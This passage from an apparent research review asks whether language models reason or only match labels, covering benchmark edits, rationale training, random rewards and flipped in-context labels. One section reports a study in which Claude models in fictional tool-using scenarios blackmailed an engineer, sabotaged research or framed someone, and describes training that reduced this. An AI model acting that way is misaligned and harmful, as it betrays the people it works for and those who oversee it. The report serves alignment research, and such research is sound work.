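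Much of the large gap between models and people on Social IQa turned out to depend on the format, since the questions and labels had not changed. Researchers had previously cited that gap as evidence that models might lack social intelligence. Some multiple-choice questions make little sense when each option is judged separately. In a science question about which animal has the greatest mass, "puppy" is right if the alternatives are a chicken and a lizard but wrong if one is an elephant. People taking the test see all the options, so comparing models with people is fairer if the models see them too.

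Some of the 24% could come from shortcuts, because listing the options may make them easier to exploit, as Borchmann acknowledges. Running the choices-only test in both formats would show how much. The Social IQa result shows that the low scores were poor evidence of a missing ability, but without that test it doesn't establish that the high scores come from social reasoning.

### Changing what the answer should be

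In an early test of this kind, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, swapped the names of the two candidates in 131 Winograd sentences. In one sentence, Emma does not pass the ball to Janie although she saw that she was open. Swapping the names should change the answer from Emma to Janie. The largest GPT-2 model they tested was right on 68% of the original sentences and 62% of the swapped ones, but it changed its answer as it should have in only 63% of cases, compared with 50% for a model choosing at random.

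They also showed that changing the answer is not enough. A program that used search engines and ignored the names changed its answer about 90% of the time, yet its expected accuracy was only 59%.

In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a wider range of edits to HellaSwag questions and to a Chinese dataset they built on the same plan. A language model drafted seven variants of each of 1,600 questions, and people checked the results. In one original question, a woman bends down and grabs a barbell, and the correct ending is that she stands and lifts it over her head.

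| Variant | What happens to the barbell question |
|---|---|
| Restatement | The barbell becomes a "weightlifting bar" and the wording changes |
| Reversal | The question gives the lift and asks what came before it |
| Cause | The question asks why she lifts the barbell |
| Ordering | The model puts three shuffled sentences in order |
| Changed scenario | She changes her mind about lifting |
| Negation | The question asks what she will not do |
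| No suitable option | She has forgotten her gloves and postpones the workout, and "none of the above" becomes an option |

On the English questions, GPT-4o scored 88.6% on the originals and 70.2% on the variants, while people scored about 96% on both. All 41 models did worse on the variants, but the losses were much larger for some types of variant than for others. Models had little trouble with restated questions, which is evidence against the idea that they know the answers only in their original wording. Negation was by far the hardest type, with an average accuracy of 9%. For nearly all the models, negation and changed scenarios together accounted for more than half of the total loss.

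An accuracy of 9% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models must have systematically preferred wrong options. In the negation variant, those options are all things the woman probably would do. This looks like the simplest form of label matching, where a model continues the story in the usual way and "not" has little effect.

The barbell example suggests that flaws in the questions also contributed. The recorded answer, "swings and lands in her arms", is ungrammatical after "The lady will not", while two of the wrong options begin with "bend" and "adjust", which fit grammatically. Li and colleagues scored the open models by log-likelihood, which favours text that reads naturally. In the changed-scenario version, where the woman decides not to lift the barbell, the recorded answer is the same, although "pulls the barbell forward" makes more sense. People's high scores suggest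 that most of the questions are better than this one, but they do not show whether the grammar disadvantaged models.

GPT-4o got both the original question and its variant right in 63.1% of cases. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, the figure would be 88.6% of 70.2%, or 62.2%. Knowing what usually happens with a barbell therefore barely helped GPT-4o answer the variants. It seems to have failed because of the variants' form, not because it lacked knowledge about the situations.

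### The car wash question

The best recent evidence began with a joke question that spread on social media in February 2026. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away should walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that the correct answer, "drive", is also ambiguous evidence. A model may have worked out that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may just favour driving in such questions. Asking about someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card separates these explanations, because that person can walk. If a test contains only trick questions, a model can pass it by always choosing the less obvious option, since that option is always correct.

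The team wrote 100 pairs of everyday decisions in which a small edit removes a hidden obstacle. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and the team kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. They then tested ten models, using the versions available in July 2026. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

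| Model | Obstacle present | Obstacle removed | Both versions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 88 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 69 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 61 | 41 |
| People | 96 | 90 | 87 |

The last column is based on the assumption that a model almost never gets both versions of a pair wrong. This happened only once across all ten models. GPT-5.4 therefore resembles the worst case in the example of 100 pairs, with about 80% of single questions right but only 61% of pairs.

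Claude Opus 4.6 noticed every obstacle and would have ranked first on a test without the edited versions. But in 19 of the 100 pairs, it still acted as if the obstacle was there after the edit had removed it, and it ranked fourth when both versions counted. All ten models made this error more often than they missed an obstacle. People sometimes made it too, and *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) studies such errors in both people and models. The figures for people are probably a little high, because the team used the same judgments to decide which pairs to keep.

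The results suggest that the best models reason, in the behavioural sense. These models changed their answers appropriately in more than 80% of pairs, which they could not have done with a fixed preference for one option. But questions like the original remained difficult. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time when the obstacle was that an object had to be at the destination. The average model chose driving 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car.

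An experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues on seven open models suggests how this error arises. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should not matter, because the car has to get there anyway. Yet six of the seven models favoured walking when the car wash was near and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preference changed with distance much like it did for a trip to a coffee shop, but with a roughly constant shift towards driving.

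So the models weighed the goal of washing the car against distance, when the goal should have settled the question. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that chose driving at every distance, showed the same pattern. It got the answer right because its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

### Replacing the correct option with "none of the others"

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct choice. The edit works on almost any such question. A model has to reject the remaining options, because it can no longer succeed by recognising a familiar answer.

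They applied this to MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and to a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. On the English version of MMLU, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40% and GPT-3.5 from 66% to 9%. On average, models lost 57% of their original score. They conclude that models rely heavily on memory and remain far from true reasoning.

Its comparisons between datasets only weakly support the memory explanation. The average loss was smaller on the private questions, at 50%, as one would expect if models had memorised some of MMLU. But the two tests differ in other ways, including the number of options. The researchers also translated the questions, since models are less likely to have seen the translations. On both tests the average loss was slightly larger after translation, whereas one would expect it to be smaller if models had memorised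 the originals.

GPT-3.5 scored 9%, while random guessing would have earned about 25%, so the model was avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models probably learned from their training text that exams often include this option but it is seldom correct. This bias is a kind of label matching, but it concerns one phrase and doesn't show that a model answers ordinary questions without reasoning.

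Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. Scores dropped by 30 to 50% when "None of the above" replaced the correct option, but stayed close to normal when it replaced a wrong one. Models that avoid choosing the phrase would show this pattern, because avoiding it lowers the score only when it is the correct answer.

They also trained a small Llama 3 model on questions that included the phrase. These are its scores before and after preference training:

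| Type of question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 64% |
| "None of the above" is correct | 29% | 58% |
| "None of the above" is wrong | 64% | 55% |
| Average of the last two rows | 46% | 56% |

The score doubled where the phrase was correct, but the model did no better on ordinary questions. It also did worse where the phrase was wrong, so part of the gain came from a stronger tendency to choose the phrase. That tendency alone would not be expected to raise the average by ten points, so the model probably also became better at detecting when no option fitted.

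People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the correct answer. In one study that Tam and colleagues cite, students averaged 61% on ordinary questions and 42% on these. A drop in a model's score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that it reasons differently from people.

Another explanation, proposed in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), is that models pick the best available option without checking whether it is good enough. This strategy works on ordinary questions but fails when the correct option is missing. It would also explain why the drops were smallest in mathematics, at roughly 15 to 20%, where a model can calculate the answer and then see that it isn't listed.

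It also makes the edit a poor fit for commonsense tasks, where the wrong options are often just less plausible than the right one. If the most sensible way to stop a door from slamming is removed from the list, a reader may reasonably choose the next best option instead of "none of the others". Medical questions have the same problem. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) edited 100 of them and asked a clinician to check the results. They kept only the 68 for which "None of the other answers" was clearly correct.

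On those 68 questions, the models trained to reason at length lost the least accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%. Sánchez Salido and her colleagues saw a similar pattern on MMLU, where newer models generally lost less. The drops had begun to shrink by early 2025, but these tests do not show whether newer models had become better at checking every option or just less reluctant to choose an unusual one. Models can also favor an unusual option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models often chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered it, but answered about 66% of the same two-option questions correctly when the researchers removed it.

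## Training on labels alone compared with training on labels and reasons

Besides deleting or rewording questions for a trained model, researchers can vary the training itself. They train one copy of a model on correct answers alone and another on the same answers with reasons, then compare the results. If labels alone mostly teach a model to match labels, the copy trained with reasons should do better, especially on questions unlike the ones it trained on.

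Kabir, Sultan and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison on everyday moral questions in *Beyond Labels*. They took 5,000 short statements from the commonsense and justice parts of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments from Hendrycks and colleagues' *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Of these statements, 57.7% are labeled "ethical" and the rest "unethical". Twelve annotators, with an average age of 23, wrote a reason for each label. In one statement, someone who usually visits grandpa on Saturdays skips a week because grandpa is lonely. The label is "unethical", and the annotator explains that staying away from a lonely man is irresponsible and suggests a video call instead. The team named the resulting dataset DFAR (Dataset for Aligning Reasons).

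Two open models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, were trained on 4,500 of the statements and tested on the other 500. Both were also tested on ETHOS, a set of 998 online comments to be classified as hate speech or not. Neither model had trained on ETHOS.

Kabir and colleagues measured accuracy and what they call the misalignment rate, the percentage of responses rated "Bad". Five people rated each response "Good" or "Bad" according to whether its reasoning seemed human-like, and the majority decided.

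| Model and training | DFAR accuracy | DFAR misalignment rate | ETHOS accuracy | ETHOS misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 36.4 | 52.0 | 12.0 | 32.8 |
| Llama-2, labels | 62.8 | 38.4 | 54.1 | 33.7 |
| Llama-2, labels and reasons | 89.4 | 9.4 | 78.8 | 18.6 |
| Mistral, original | 45.4 | 35.4 | 54.7 | 9.6 |
| Mistral, labels | 47.4 | 18.6 | 56.8 | 10.6 |
| Mistral, labels and reasons | 82.2 | 12.2 | 59.6 | 5.3 |

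Adding reasons raised accuracy on DFAR by 27 points for Llama-2 and 35 for Mistral. On ETHOS, Llama-2 gained 25 points but Mistral only 3. Kabir and colleagues conclude that training with reasons brings models closer to human ethics and makes their responses more human-like.

The gains on DFAR look large partly because the label-only models did so badly. Always answering "ethical" would score about 58%, more than Mistral scored after ten passes through the labels. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, reached 78.6% from labels alone, and so did a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. A model could therefore learn a lot from the labels, but something about the training kept Llama-2 and Mistral from doing so. Llama-2 trained with reasons beat label-only BERT by 11 points, and Mistral trained with reasons beat it by 4. Label-only training can also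 do well on ETHICS itself. RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, scored 90.4% on the commonsense part, according to a copy of the dataset's leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

The testing conditions may also have favoured the models trained with reasons. Kabir and colleagues tried five ways of wording the request, picked the one that worked best for those models, and used it for every model. Wording can greatly affect scores on these statements. In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023), GPT-4 scored 95% on short commonsense stories when asked whether an action was ethically acceptable, but 78% when asked whether the author had done the right thing.

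Some of the improvement probably came from learning to give a clear answer. The original Llama-2 scored 12% on ETHOS, where guessing would score about 50%, which suggests that many of its responses did not count as either answer.

### A long reason and a one-word label

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text it is supposed to produce. For a statement x with label y, the label-only loss is:

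loss = −log P(y | x)

With reasons, the model has to predict the label and then the T tokens of the reason, r₁ to r_T:

loss = −[log P(y | x) + log P(r₁ | x, y) + … + log P(r_T | x, y, r₁, …, r_T₋₁)] / (T + 1)

The second formula averages over all the tokens. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) describe this as the common method in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, but point out that it can let a long reason outweigh the label.

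DFAR's reasons average 467 characters, or somewhat under 100 words. Suppose a reason has 100 tokens and the label has one, so the label accounts for one of the 101 terms in the sum. If the model gives each of the two labels a probability of 50%, the label contributes 0.69 to the sum. If it gives each token of the reason a probability of about 22%, the reason contributes about 150.

| What the model learns | Loss before | Loss after |
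|---|---|---|
| To be certain of the correct label | 1.492 | 1.485 |
| To raise each reason token's probability from 22.3% to 22.7% | 1.492 | 1.477 |

Training on labels and reasons mainly rewards the model for sounding like the annotators. A barely noticeable improvement in its explanations lowers the loss twice as much as going from a coin flip to certainty about the verdict. The label still has some influence, and a model that learns to explain moral judgments may get better at making them.

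In the sample responses, the models trained on reasons give the verdict before explaining it, so the explanation cannot have produced the verdict in the same response. The reasons often repeat the verdict (the one about grandpa calls the decision unethical), but this repetition teaches the model little about choosing a label, because the model can copy the word it has just written.

Training on reasons could still have improved the verdicts by changing the model more generally. The reasons gave the models roughly a hundred times as much text as the labels did, and this text was about the kinds of situation in the test. Training another copy on the same reasons, with each one attached to the wrong statement, would help show whether their content mattered. If accuracy rose just as much, the models could not have been learning why a particular action was wrong. Kabir and colleagues did not run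 this control.

### What the judges rated

The misalignment rate is even weaker evidence about how the models reached their verdicts. The judges decided only whether a response seemed like human reasoning. Measuring faithfulness, or whether the stated reason contributed to the verdict, requires other tests.

One statement in the study is about a young chef who loved experimenting with exotic fruits. Both trained versions of Llama-2 called it ethical. The version trained only on labels justified this with a confused remark about a child-friendly restaurant and employees' wages. The version also trained on reasons wrote that exotic fruits are rare and expensive, so customers would enjoy trying them. That explanation is far better, but this version was trained on 4,500 examples of the annotators' writing, while the label-only version had none.

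The judges also often approved of responses whose verdicts did not match the labels. Label-trained Mistral got 52.6% of the DFAR statements wrong, yet the judges rated only 18.6% of its responses as bad. If both figures describe the same responses, at least 34% of them earned a "Good" despite a verdict that did not match the label. In one published example, three of the five judges approved a response that called a statement about not walking an uncle's dog neither ethical nor unethical. The judges may have been generous, or they may have disagreed with the labels. In either case, a low misalignment rate does not mean that a model judges actions as people do.

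DFAR's reasons also may not record how people reason, because annotators wrote them to explain why a statement had its label. A model that imitated these reasons perfectly would learn how people defend a moral verdict, which may differ from how they reach one.

### When reasons lower accuracy

Two larger studies from 2025 suggest that the DFAR result does not hold in general. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained Llama-2 7B on 18 tasks with 20,000 examples each. They trained one version to give only the answer and another to write a reason before the answer. GPT-3.5 supplied the reasons, and the team kept only those that had led it to the correct answer.

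Adding reasons to the training labels lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. It raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematics problems, and also raised it on the two sets of ARC science questions. Zhu and colleagues found that reasons tended to help more on tasks that were harder for the label-only model. This makes sense if a mathematics problem has steps that a model can write down, while the answer to an easy question comes from recognising something in the text.

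WinoGrande, which uses trophy-style sentences, was one of the tasks where training on reasons hurt performance. In one sentence, Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter to watch TV because one of them wakes up late. The right choice is Jeffrey, but the model trained on reasons wrote that "the other person" wakes up late and chose Hunter. The team collected 100 cases like this, in which the label-only model was right and the model trained on reasons was wrong. In 57 of them the written reason made no sense, and in another 18 it missed the point of the question. The model had learned the form of an explanation but could not reliably produce a good one. A person would probably see the answer to such a question without working through an explanation, so explaining every answer is not obviously more human.

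To find out what caused the harm, Zhu and colleagues replaced the reasons with meaningless placeholder tokens of the same average length. Accuracy returned to about the label-only level on all three tasks they tried, including WinoGrande. They conclude that the content of the reasons caused the harm, since the extra length and computation made no difference. But the placeholders were always the same, so the model could learn to predict them almost immediately, after which they would hardly affect the loss. The experiment therefore does not rule out that real reasons did harm by contributing so much to the loss that the model learned less from the answers.

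Training on reasons brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy on most of the tasks, including some where reasons didn't raise accuracy. The team sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. On the harder ARC questions, the label-only model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 10 for the model trained on reasons. Label-only training had increased the model's confidence more than its accuracy.

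Shi and colleagues tested the drowning-out explanation more directly. They gathered 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of language task, from sentiment analysis to commonsense inference, and had Hunyuan-turbo, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, write 252,507 reasons. They then trained Qwen1.5 models of several sizes in different ways. In the method they call Align, they calculated the average loss for the labels and the average loss for the reasons separately, and added the two:

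loss = (average over label tokens) + (average over reason tokens)

If the label is one token and the reason is 100, this raises the label's weight from about 1% to 50%. The table shows accuracy on a reading task that requires common sense, for models with 0.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Training | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
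| Labels only | 56.6% | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| Reason, then label | 41.3% | 68.3% | 85.6% |
| Label, then reason | 50.6% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| Separate losses (Align) | 62.8% | 90.2% | 94.7% |

Shi and colleagues' models did worse at every size when trained with DFAR, which puts the label before the reason, than when trained on labels alone. Align was the only method that consistently beat label-only training, but for the larger models the difference was less than one point. When the team varied the weights of the two losses, equal weights worked best. So the reasons were useful, but giving the labels too little weight could easily outweigh the benefit.

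Shi and colleagues also trained models on every kind of task except the one they would be tested on. If training on reasons teaches a model to think rather than just match labels, the benefit should be clearest here. On the commonsense reading task, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% after label-only training and 73.1% after Align. The smallest model gained more on some other tasks, including one on Chinese linguistics, where it rose from 26.9% to 41.1%.

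Half a point is far less than the 27 and 35 points that Kabir and colleagues reported. The most likely explanation is that Shi and colleagues' label-only models had learned their task well, while the label-only models in the DFAR experiment had not. The studies also differ in language, tasks and who wrote the reasons, and all the models are small by current standards.

### Teaching a model why to behave well

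The strongest evidence that reasons help comes from tasks where a model has to choose what to do as well as what to answer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a problem that Anthropic had found in its Claude models. In fictional scenarios, a model with access to tools such as email could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time, averaged over the three types of scenario.

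The team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios, and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. This resembles training on labels, since the examples mainly showed the right action. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, even though the training cases closely resembled the test. The team then generated new responses while instructing the assistant to think carefully about ethics, honesty and established rules, and deleted this instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but explained its values at more length in the second. Training on the second set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

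Like the DFAR experiment, this comparison keeps the right answer fixed and changes the explanation. The control is imperfect because the instruction may also have changed other aspects of the responses, such as how cautiously the assistant worked. But the starting point was much stronger than in the DFAR experiment, where the label-only models had barely learned the task.

With more of these examples, about 85 million tokens in all, misbehaviour fell to about 1%. But training on cases similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations.

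Training on advice generalised further than training on test-like cases. In the advice examples, a user asks for help with an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives a thoughtful reply. The assistant faces no temptation itself and has no tools, so the model could not learn the test's correct actions by copying. Training on 3 million tokens of advice reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model did best in the audits. The results depended heavily on the quality of the replies, each of which Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

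In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour alone, and that doing both works best. Their results fit that view, but also fit the idea that the model learned what sort of character to play. Before any of this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. A name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so some of the model's good behaviour depended on a cue, much as a label matcher's answers do. Training on stories about kind AIs might tie good behaviour to more cues without teaching the model why that behaviour is good. This may be enough for someone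 who wants the model to behave well, but it leaves open whether the model reasons about ethics.

The results also provide little evidence about ordinary commonsense tasks. A question about a trophy and a suitcase involves no principle comparable to honesty, and models already answer most such questions correctly.

### Random rewards

Sometimes a model improves even when its training signal contains no information about which answers are correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this for reinforcement learning on graded answers, a common way to train models in mathematics. Like labels, the grades show whether a final answer is right but not why.

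Each answer receives a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training method then calculates how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group, the model's other answers to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Chinese model specialised in mathematics, improved almost as much on the MATH-500 test when a coin flip decided the rewards as when the rewards were correct. This is surprising because random rewards give correct and incorrect answers the same advantage on average. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues also reported what happened when they rewarded wrong answers, or just the right format.

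| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 points |
| Random choice | 21.4 points |
| Correct format | 13.8 points |

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a habit the model already had. It often worked through problems by writing computer code, which it could not run, and answers with code tended to be correct more often. Spurious rewards raised the share of answers with such code from 65% to over 90%. The training method limits how far each update can change the model, and they argue that this limit favours whatever the model already does often. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which lack such a helpful habit, often gained nothing.

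Others suspect that the model had memorised the test. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review this debate in *Checking the Checkers*. They cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the model's release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. But Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help even on problems the model has not seen. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

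The score would rise under either explanation. The rewards may have encouraged the model to work through problems in code, which would draw out reasoning it could already do, or they may have led it to retrieve stored answers, which would make it better at reproducing labels.

An improvement after training on labels doesn't show that the labels taught the model how to find the answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards can make an ability more usable if the model can already produce the relevant behaviour.

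This result concerns mathematics and mainly one family of models. Commonsense questions may have no equivalent of the coding habit, since most need only a step or two. The same control would still be useful there, as would the simpler one of flipping the labels on the solved examples in a prompt. If Llama-2 had improved on DFAR after training on random verdicts, some of its gain from the real verdicts would have come from learning to answer in the expected form.

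## Models compared before and after alignment training

Developers often release a base model together with the aligned model they made from it. Researchers can give both models the same questions to find out what alignment training changed. If the aligned model scores higher, it may have become better at working out answers, or it may only have learned to respond to a question with an answer in the expected form.

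### Swapping the labels in the examples

Testers can alter the solved examples they put before a question. Suppose a prompt contains four labelled film reviews, followed by a fifth, "Warm, funny and clever", for the model to label. The table shows four versions of this prompt.

| Review | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish" | positive | positive | negative | foo |
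| "I wanted my money back" | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| "The whole cast is wonderful" | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| "Dull and far too long" | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| Answer to the fifth review that fits the examples | positive | none | negative | foo |

With flipped labels, the correct answer for the fifth review is "positive" by the ordinary meaning of the words but "negative" by the pattern in the examples. Researchers usually grade answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that ignores the examples keeps its usual score, while one that understands every review and follows the examples perfectly scores 0%. A score near 50% is hard to interpret because the model may be guessing or may be following the examples half the time.

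*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, including GPT-3, with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks, which included CommonsenseQA. In a multiple-choice example, a random label is an option picked without regard to whether it answers the question, so the models can't have learned from the examples which answers make sense. They must have brought that knowledge from pretraining, and the examples mainly showed them what sort of question and answer to expect. When random English words replaced the answers, scores under the usual scoring method were 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels.

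One of the six models, MetaICL, had extra training on many tasks with solved examples in the prompt, so it resembles later instruction-tuned models. Using random labels in the examples lowered its score by less than one point. Min and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to use the format of the examples and ignore which label goes with which question.

The set of labels used in the examples still matters. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six small base models eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% when the examples used both labels. With eight nonsense labels, they gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%. In effect, the labels worked as a list of permitted answers. Random labels leave that list intact, which helps explain why they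 reduce performance so little.

Flipping the labels also keeps the list of labels the same, but it gives the model a consistent rule to learn. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning affects this learning. They compared three sizes of PaLM, a base model from Google, with their instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM. Each prompt had 16 examples per label. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, and the smallest model gained the most, 9.6 points. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, so it mostly followed the examples. Flan-PaLM's accuracy never fell below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning made the models better at learning labels from examples, but strengthened their reliance on the labels'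 usual meanings even more.

This need not happen with every kind of alignment training. In the same study, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model in the InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Instruction tuning typically uses ordinary words as labels, so little in training teaches a model that "positive" could mean anything else. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports this explanation, since training on tasks with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although the training data contained none.

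### Follow-ups on newer models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training, using eight classification tasks. Averaging the published accuracies over the tasks gives these figures:

| Examples in the prompt | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| Eight with correct labels | 79.7% | 79.3% |
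| Eight with flipped labels | 47.2% | 52.8% |

The base model again followed flipped labels more readily than the aligned model. Its accuracy was lower on six of the eight tasks, including short film reviews, where it scored 37.4% against the aligned model's 47.4%.

In Krishna Kumar's results, the base model followed the flipped examples on about 63% of the film reviews. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also found that small models could learn tasks with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that models of this size cannot learn flipped labels, because their "semantic override rate" was zero. That rate is always zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both.

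The prompts in this experiment began with an instruction to classify each review as positive or negative. The flipped examples contradicted that instruction, so a model trained to follow instructions might ignore the examples. The aligned model's higher accuracy could therefore come from following the instruction as much as from an inability to learn from the examples.

A more precise measurement suggests that alignment training can leave the balance almost unchanged. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-4B twelve labeled sentences, for example about animals and food, and used the words "animal" and "food" as labels in either the ordinary or the swapped way. They calculated a margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. With ordinary labels, the examples and the meanings of the words pull in the same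 direction. With swapped labels, they pull in opposite directions:

ordinary margin = pull of examples + pull of meaning

swapped margin = pull of examples − pull of meaning

The influence of the examples is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and the influence of meaning is half their difference. The base model's margins were 5.40 and 0.35, so the two influences were about 2.9 and 2.5.

| Qwen3-4B | Pull of examples | Pull of meaning | Meaning ÷ examples |
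|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| Aligned | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.92 |

Both the labels' usual meanings and the examples had roughly 2.5 times as much influence after alignment training. The aligned model was much more confident when the labels had their usual meanings, but still nearly undecided when they were swapped. Model size affected the balance between the two influences more than alignment training did. Among the Qwen3 base models, the ratio of the meanings' influence to the examples' influence fell from 1.03 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.73 at 8 billion, so the larger models followed swapped labels more. Gao and Gao tested only one aligned model, so alignment training may still favor the usual meanings over the examples in other models.

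Telling a model what the labels mean does not solve the problem. *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) reports scores on prompts that gave each label a definition that contradicted its usual meaning. The scores are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives every label equal weight.

| Training | Ordinary definitions | Contradictory definitions |
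|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.630 | 0.105 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.772 | 0.165 |
| Tuning designed to make the model use definitions | 0.766 | 0.522 |

The last two models scored about the same on the ordinary test, although one relied far more on the usual meanings of the label words. Instruction tuning had raised the model's score on the ordinary test by 14 points but did little to improve its use of definitions.

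Relying on familiar label words resembles label matching but differs from it, because a model that calls a favorable review "positive" despite examples with flipped labels may still have understood the review. These experiments test whether a model uses new information about what an answer should look like, not whether it can do commonsense reasoning, such as working out who in a story is upset or why a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase.

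### Human biases after instruction tuning

Alignment training could also make a model's errors more like people's. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested models for three biases found in people. In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior third option makes one of the original two more attractive. In the certainty effect, people give too much weight to a sure outcome relative to a probable one. Belief bias, a content effect, is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. The biases appeared in various models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families and were stronger in instruction-tuned models such as Flan-T5, Mistral-Instruct and GPT-4.

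*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that instruction tuning influences these biases much less than pretraining does. Models tuned on different sets of instructions mostly kept the biases from their own pretraining.

The two findings are compatible if alignment training makes existing biases easier to measure. Suppose a base model ignores the question half the time and picks an option at random. The other half of the time, a decoy raises its preference for one option by 20 percentage points. A test will then find an effect of 10 points. If alignment training gets the model to take every question into account, the measured effect will double to 20 points, though the underlying bias is the same. Its accuracy on ordinary questions would rise for the same reason. An increase in human-like errors after alignment training is therefore weak evidence that the model thinks more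 like a person.

### How much the base model could already do

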